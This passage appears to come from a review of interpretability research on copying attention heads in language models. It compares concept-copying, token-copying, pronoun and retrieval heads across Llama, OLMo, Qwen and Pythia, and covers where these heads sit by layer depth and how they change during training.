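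1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again followed by "w".
2. Make a second prompt with different random tokens in place of everything before the line break, so that "waxwing" no longer appears there.
3. Run the second prompt, but at the last random token before the final "w", give one head the output it had in the first prompt.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax", which the model predicts one position later.

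The concept-copying score is the average rise in probability over 1,024 names and phrases. Feucht and colleagues replaced the head's output at the position where the next token is "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" from there is probably carrying the whole word. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the rise in the probability of the first token at the position where they replaced the output.

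The study covered the 16 strongest heads of each kind in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. The concept-copying heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while the token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Few heads ranked high on both scores. The table gives the layers of some of the strongest heads.

| Model | What the heads copy | Layers | Relative depth |
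|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Concepts (strongest head) | 14 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tokens (third-strongest head) | 11 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Concepts (four strongest heads) | 10, 10, 15, 17 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.47, 0.53 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Tokens (three of the four strongest) | 9, 18, 21 | 0.28, 0.56, 0.66 |

The two kinds overlap a good deal. Both models have a strong token-copying head in the first half of the network, so copying a token doesn't require a late layer.

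The position at which the concept-copying score is measured also limits which heads can score high. The output of a last-layer head at the last random token can change only the prediction made there, which is for "w". It can't affect the prediction of "ax", because only an attention head in a later layer could carry the information to the next position. Every head in the last layer therefore has a concept-copying score of exactly zero, and heads in the layer before it have only one layer left to pass their information on. The token-copying score has no such limit. Even if heads that carry whole words were spread evenly over the network, the concept-copying test would find fewer of them near the end.

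The effects are also small. The strongest concept-copying head in Llama 2 7B, head 1 in layer 14, raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and the second-strongest raises it by about a tenth of that. Tiny differences determine the order of the other heads, although averaging over 1,024 names makes these differences more reliable than a single measurement.

Attention patterns give a second kind of evidence. When the next word has several tokens, the concept-copying heads tend to attend to that word's last token in the earlier copy, where models usually store the whole word's meaning. Token-copying heads attend to its first token, which is the one that comes next. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between the copying score and the matching attention score is 0.44 for concepts and 0.63 for tokens. Attention to a word's last token doesn't depend on later layers, so ranking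 heads by that attention score would compare depths more fairly.

The evidence that concept-copying and token-copying heads do different jobs is stronger than the evidence on depth. Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words and the start of a parallel list, which the models had to continue by translating or copying. Disabling the strongest concept-copying heads in Llama 2 7B harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. Disabling token-copying heads had the reverse effect. Neither intervention did much harm to the copying of English words, which the model can do with either kind of head. When the 32 strongest token-copying heads (about 3% of all heads) were disabled, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase a sentence that it would otherwise have copied word for word. The results for token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia.

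In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of concept-copying heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads evidently carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages.

In both Llama models, the strongest concept-copying head is also by far the strongest "function vector" head, one whose output specifies which task the model should perform. Inserting the outputs of function vector heads changed the language of a translation but not its meaning. The most prominent example of early-middle concept copying may therefore both copy concepts and specify the task.

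### Pronouns

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), applies the same distinction to pronouns. A text might mention a technician ("he") and then a customer ("she"), and continue "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". A model can copy the technician's pronoun, "he", or repeat the most recent pronoun, "she". Trinley and colleagues treat the first as concept copying and the second as token copying.

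To rank the heads for each route, they swapped the order of the sentences and patched one head at a time at the final position. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads together on 50 new examples. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after.

| Model | Concept heads disabled | Accuracy | Token heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
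| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

(For the token heads of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, the paper also prints changes of +0.40 and −0.36, which don't match these accuracies.)

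In four or five of the six models, at most a few dozen heads do much of the concept copying. Disabling equally many random heads caused a drop of no more than 7 points. Llama is the exception, because disabling its concept-copying heads caused only a small drop, equal to the drop from disabling random heads. The token-copying results are much harder to interpret. Trinley and colleagues conclude that token copying is spread over many weak heads, which fits OLMo-2 13B but not Qwen, where disabling a single head nearly doubled the accuracy. In OLMo-2 1B, disabling the token-copying heads caused a 36-point drop, but disabling the same number of random heads caused a 22-point drop.

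They take the gains in Llama and Qwen to mean that the two routes compete. But in their example of the token test, the technician comes last, so the latest pronoun is also the correct one. Disabling heads that repeat the latest pronoun should therefore lower accuracy. The gains show that the disabled heads were reducing accuracy on these prompts, but the reason is unknown.

Trinley and colleagues don't give layer numbers for these heads, but they report the layer where exchanging part of the residual stream between two prompts best transfers each behaviour. This layer is the same for the technician's own pronoun and the latest pronoun in Llama 3.1 8B (layer 8 of 32, relative depth 0.25), Gemma 2 9B (10 of 42, 0.24) and Qwen2.5 7B (14 of 28, 0.50). For OLMo-2 7B, the paper gives different layers in different places. The vectors at a given layer contain the output of all earlier heads, so these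 results show where the information is present but not where the heads are. Still, if token copying generally happened later than concept copying, the two layers would probably differ in at least one of the first three models.

### Layers that write the answer and layers that prepare it

A study of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, separates the two roles more directly. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used short prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They isolated a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers in three passes:

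1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the vector at the position of the name.
2. Insert that vector in a prompt with a placeholder instead of the name, run the layers of the window, and save the vector at the final position.
3. Insert the second vector in a fresh copy of the placeholder prompt and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

So the final position can read the real name only inside the window. In the main version of the test, the researchers also stopped that position from attending to the placeholder outside the window.

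Windows in the first half of the network never produced the right name. Success with 8-layer windows peaked around layer 20 (relative depth 0.56), collapsed around layer 24 (0.67) and partly recovered towards the end. The best 12-layer windows were near the end of the network and came close to full success. The locations of these peaks are approximate because even the narrowest window covers more than a fifth of the network.

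The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing attention to the name in one 8-layer window at a time. They set these attention shares to zero after the softmax, which leaves the shares of all other tokens unchanged. Removal in the first half of the layers caused few or no failures. It did the most damage just past the middle and at the very end. Around layer 24, it did very little damage in four of the five prompt types. Both tests therefore suggest two groups of layers with a gap between them.

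It's surprising that removing attention just past the middle does so much harm if a window near the end can supply the name almost unaided. The results may differ because the isolation test used easier cases. It included only single-token names, dropped one type of prompt, and excluded examples that had already failed when the tokens around the name could not attend to it.

When He and colleagues stopped those surrounding tokens from attending to the name, the model often failed to reproduce it, even though the final position could still attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two types of prompt, it often gave a wrong answer altogether. In those prompts, the final position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers, and restoring that attention to its earlier values made the model name the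 right person again in almost all cases.

So the surrounding tokens help determine where the late layers attend. The model almost always failed when it could read only those tokens, which suggests they generally don't store the name. Adding a description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers in this setting, but most were still wrong. An incorrect description or the phrase "a human" made little difference.

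The preparation can happen very early. After the surrounding tokens were blocked from attending to the name, restoring that attention in only layers 5 and 6 substantially improved exact copying in the two types of prompt that the blocking had harmed most. These layers are at a relative depth of about 0.15, far earlier than the layers that bring the name to the final position. A test that measures only a head's effect at the final position would miss this preparation.

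First-half layers also seem to help later layers. In a variant of the isolation test, the layers outside the window could attend to the placeholder where the name should have been. Success rates generally went up, most of all for windows near the end, although one would expect the placeholder to confuse the model. He et al. conclude that early attention to the right position helps later layers read it, whatever word is there.

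These results concern whole attention layers in one model, Qwen3-8B. Each layer has 32 heads, and the experiments don't show which of them copy.

### Passages in long texts

Retrieval heads copy from a passage that may lie thousands of tokens back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short answer in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for it. A head scores a hit whenever the token to which it attends most is part of the hidden answer and is also the token that the model generates at that moment. Its retrieval score is

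(answer tokens on which the head scores a hit) / (all answer tokens)

If the answer has ten tokens and the head gets a hit on nine, its score is 0.9. The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, about 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads, or roughly 30 to 60 in a model with 1,024 heads, while 45% to 73% never scored a hit. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads pushed accuracy on the task below 50% in every model tested, and disabling 50 other heads had a much weaker effect. The score measures only attention, but this experiment shows that the high-scoring heads as a group support retrieval.

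Wu and colleagues show the positions of these heads in heat maps and don't summarize them by depth. They report that the scores of different model families have a correlation below 0.1, but this is weak evidence that the heads sit at different depths in each family, because the correlation compares heads one by one and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If one model's only retrieval head were number 3 in layer 15, and another's were number 20 in layer 15, their depth profiles would be identical but their scores would be almost uncorrelated.

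When a model failed to find the answer and hallucinated one, its retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink. A survey of average attention on ordinary text would probably classify many of these heads as sink heads.

Later work has adopted the retrieval score; for example, *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses it to choose heads for improving performance on long texts. Reusing the score does not by itself replicate the original results. A count of retrieval heads by layer in newer models would be more useful here than another overall percentage.

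### Larger models and other families

The deepest model in the study by Wu and colleagues is Yi-34B, with 60 layers. Trinley and colleagues studied models with up to 80 layers, but for their four largest models they measured the layer at which the answer appears and did not test individual heads. They replaced the whole residual-stream vector with the vector from another prompt and looked for the last layer at which the model still preferred its original pronoun. If the vector is replaced at or before that layer, later layers can evidently retrieve the pronoun from the text again, but after that layer the inserted vector determines the answer. The table shows the layers they selected for the pronoun that belongs to the technician or other subject.

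| Model | Number of layers | Selected layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 40 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 64 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |

In all four models, layers in the second half can still supply the pronoun. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the search used only 200 examples and, in three of the models, returned layer 0 for at least one of the other two mechanisms, the latest pronoun and the stereotypical one.

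Not all copying heads are late, since OLMo-2 7B and Llama 2 7B have strong token-copying heads at relative depths of 0.28 and 0.34. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that when a model has to answer with a particular word from the text, attention in the second half of its layers usually brings that word to the final position. This fits the results for GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and the four larger models, which together cover five families and three ways of testing. These studies report no scores for individual copying heads in models with more than 60 layers, so the data don't show whether such heads keep the same relative depth as models grow or cluster in a fixed number of final layers.

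### Different circuits for the same task

A single map of copying heads can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find the connections that five Pythia models need for a simple copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C. They varied how common the tokens were and ran the search three times for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

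The circuits looked different, even between repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency. But connections that appeared in only one condition also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance. The method removes connections one at a time, and where two are interchangeable, small differences determine which one remains.

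If the two surviving alternatives are in different layers, the depth profile changes even though the model is the same. Anyone comparing the depth of copying between models should therefore repeat the search and use only the connections that appear in most runs. The GPT-2 small map came from a manual search using one kind of sentence, so it may also omit heads that could perform the same function.

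### Changes during training

A head cannot move to another layer during training, so the depth of copying can change only if heads in some layers start or stop copying. Several studies of saved checkpoints show that heads do both.

The copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied in Pythia support the wrong name very early in training. Accuracy on the task with repeated names is lowest after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps in the 160M and 410M models and after 1,000 steps in the 1B model, all within the first 2% of training. General prediction keeps improving during this time. Nine further training runs of the 160M model, with other random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same drop.

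The suppressor L8H9 in the 160M model, at a relative depth of 0.67, develops later. In this head, the final position gives the second mention of the repeated name less than 1% of its attention at the low point and most of its attention by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin tested how much this matters by copying the suppressing head's fully trained weights into the early checkpoint. In the three Pythia models, this change alone produced 35% to 68% of training's total improvement in the score difference between the two names. A depth profile of copying heads taken at the low point would thus include heads whose effect the finished model largely counteracts.

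In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a slower change in OLMo-2 7B. Their prompts define endings for invented words. For example, a prompt might give "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", with definitions that imply "wug-or-nak" for "big many wug". A model that copies the ending of the closest example outputs "wug-or-um". The researchers blocked attention from the answer position to either the misleading ending or the word "many" and compared the effects.

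Early in training, the misleading ending had more influence than the word "many". "Many" overtook it after 336 to 630 billion tokens, or 8% to 16% of the model's 4 trillion training tokens. In the same interval, the five heads that most directly favoured the correct answer overtook the five that most directly favoured the copied one. Accuracy in choosing among four answers rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model didn't write the correct form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

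The decline in copying alone does not explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues penalized ten copying heads in a small model, SmolLM2-360M, during further training until the heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still could not produce the correct form, because suppressing copying did not teach it the new computation it needed.

Feucht and colleagues found that some of the strongest concept-copying heads in OLMo-2 7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so these heads seem to have started as ordinary induction heads. The pattern is less clear in Pythia 6.9B. If many heads switch from copying tokens to copying whole words, the early-middle layers lose token-copying heads during training, and the remaining ones are in later layers on average. This could partly explain why token copying appears in later layers in a finished model.

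The positions of copying heads hardly change after the main training. Wu and colleagues compared base models with variants trained further for chat or on long texts, and with one expanded into a mixture of experts. The heads' retrieval scores in each base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its variants. Llama 2 7B, for example, used largely the same retrieval heads after its context length grew from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens.
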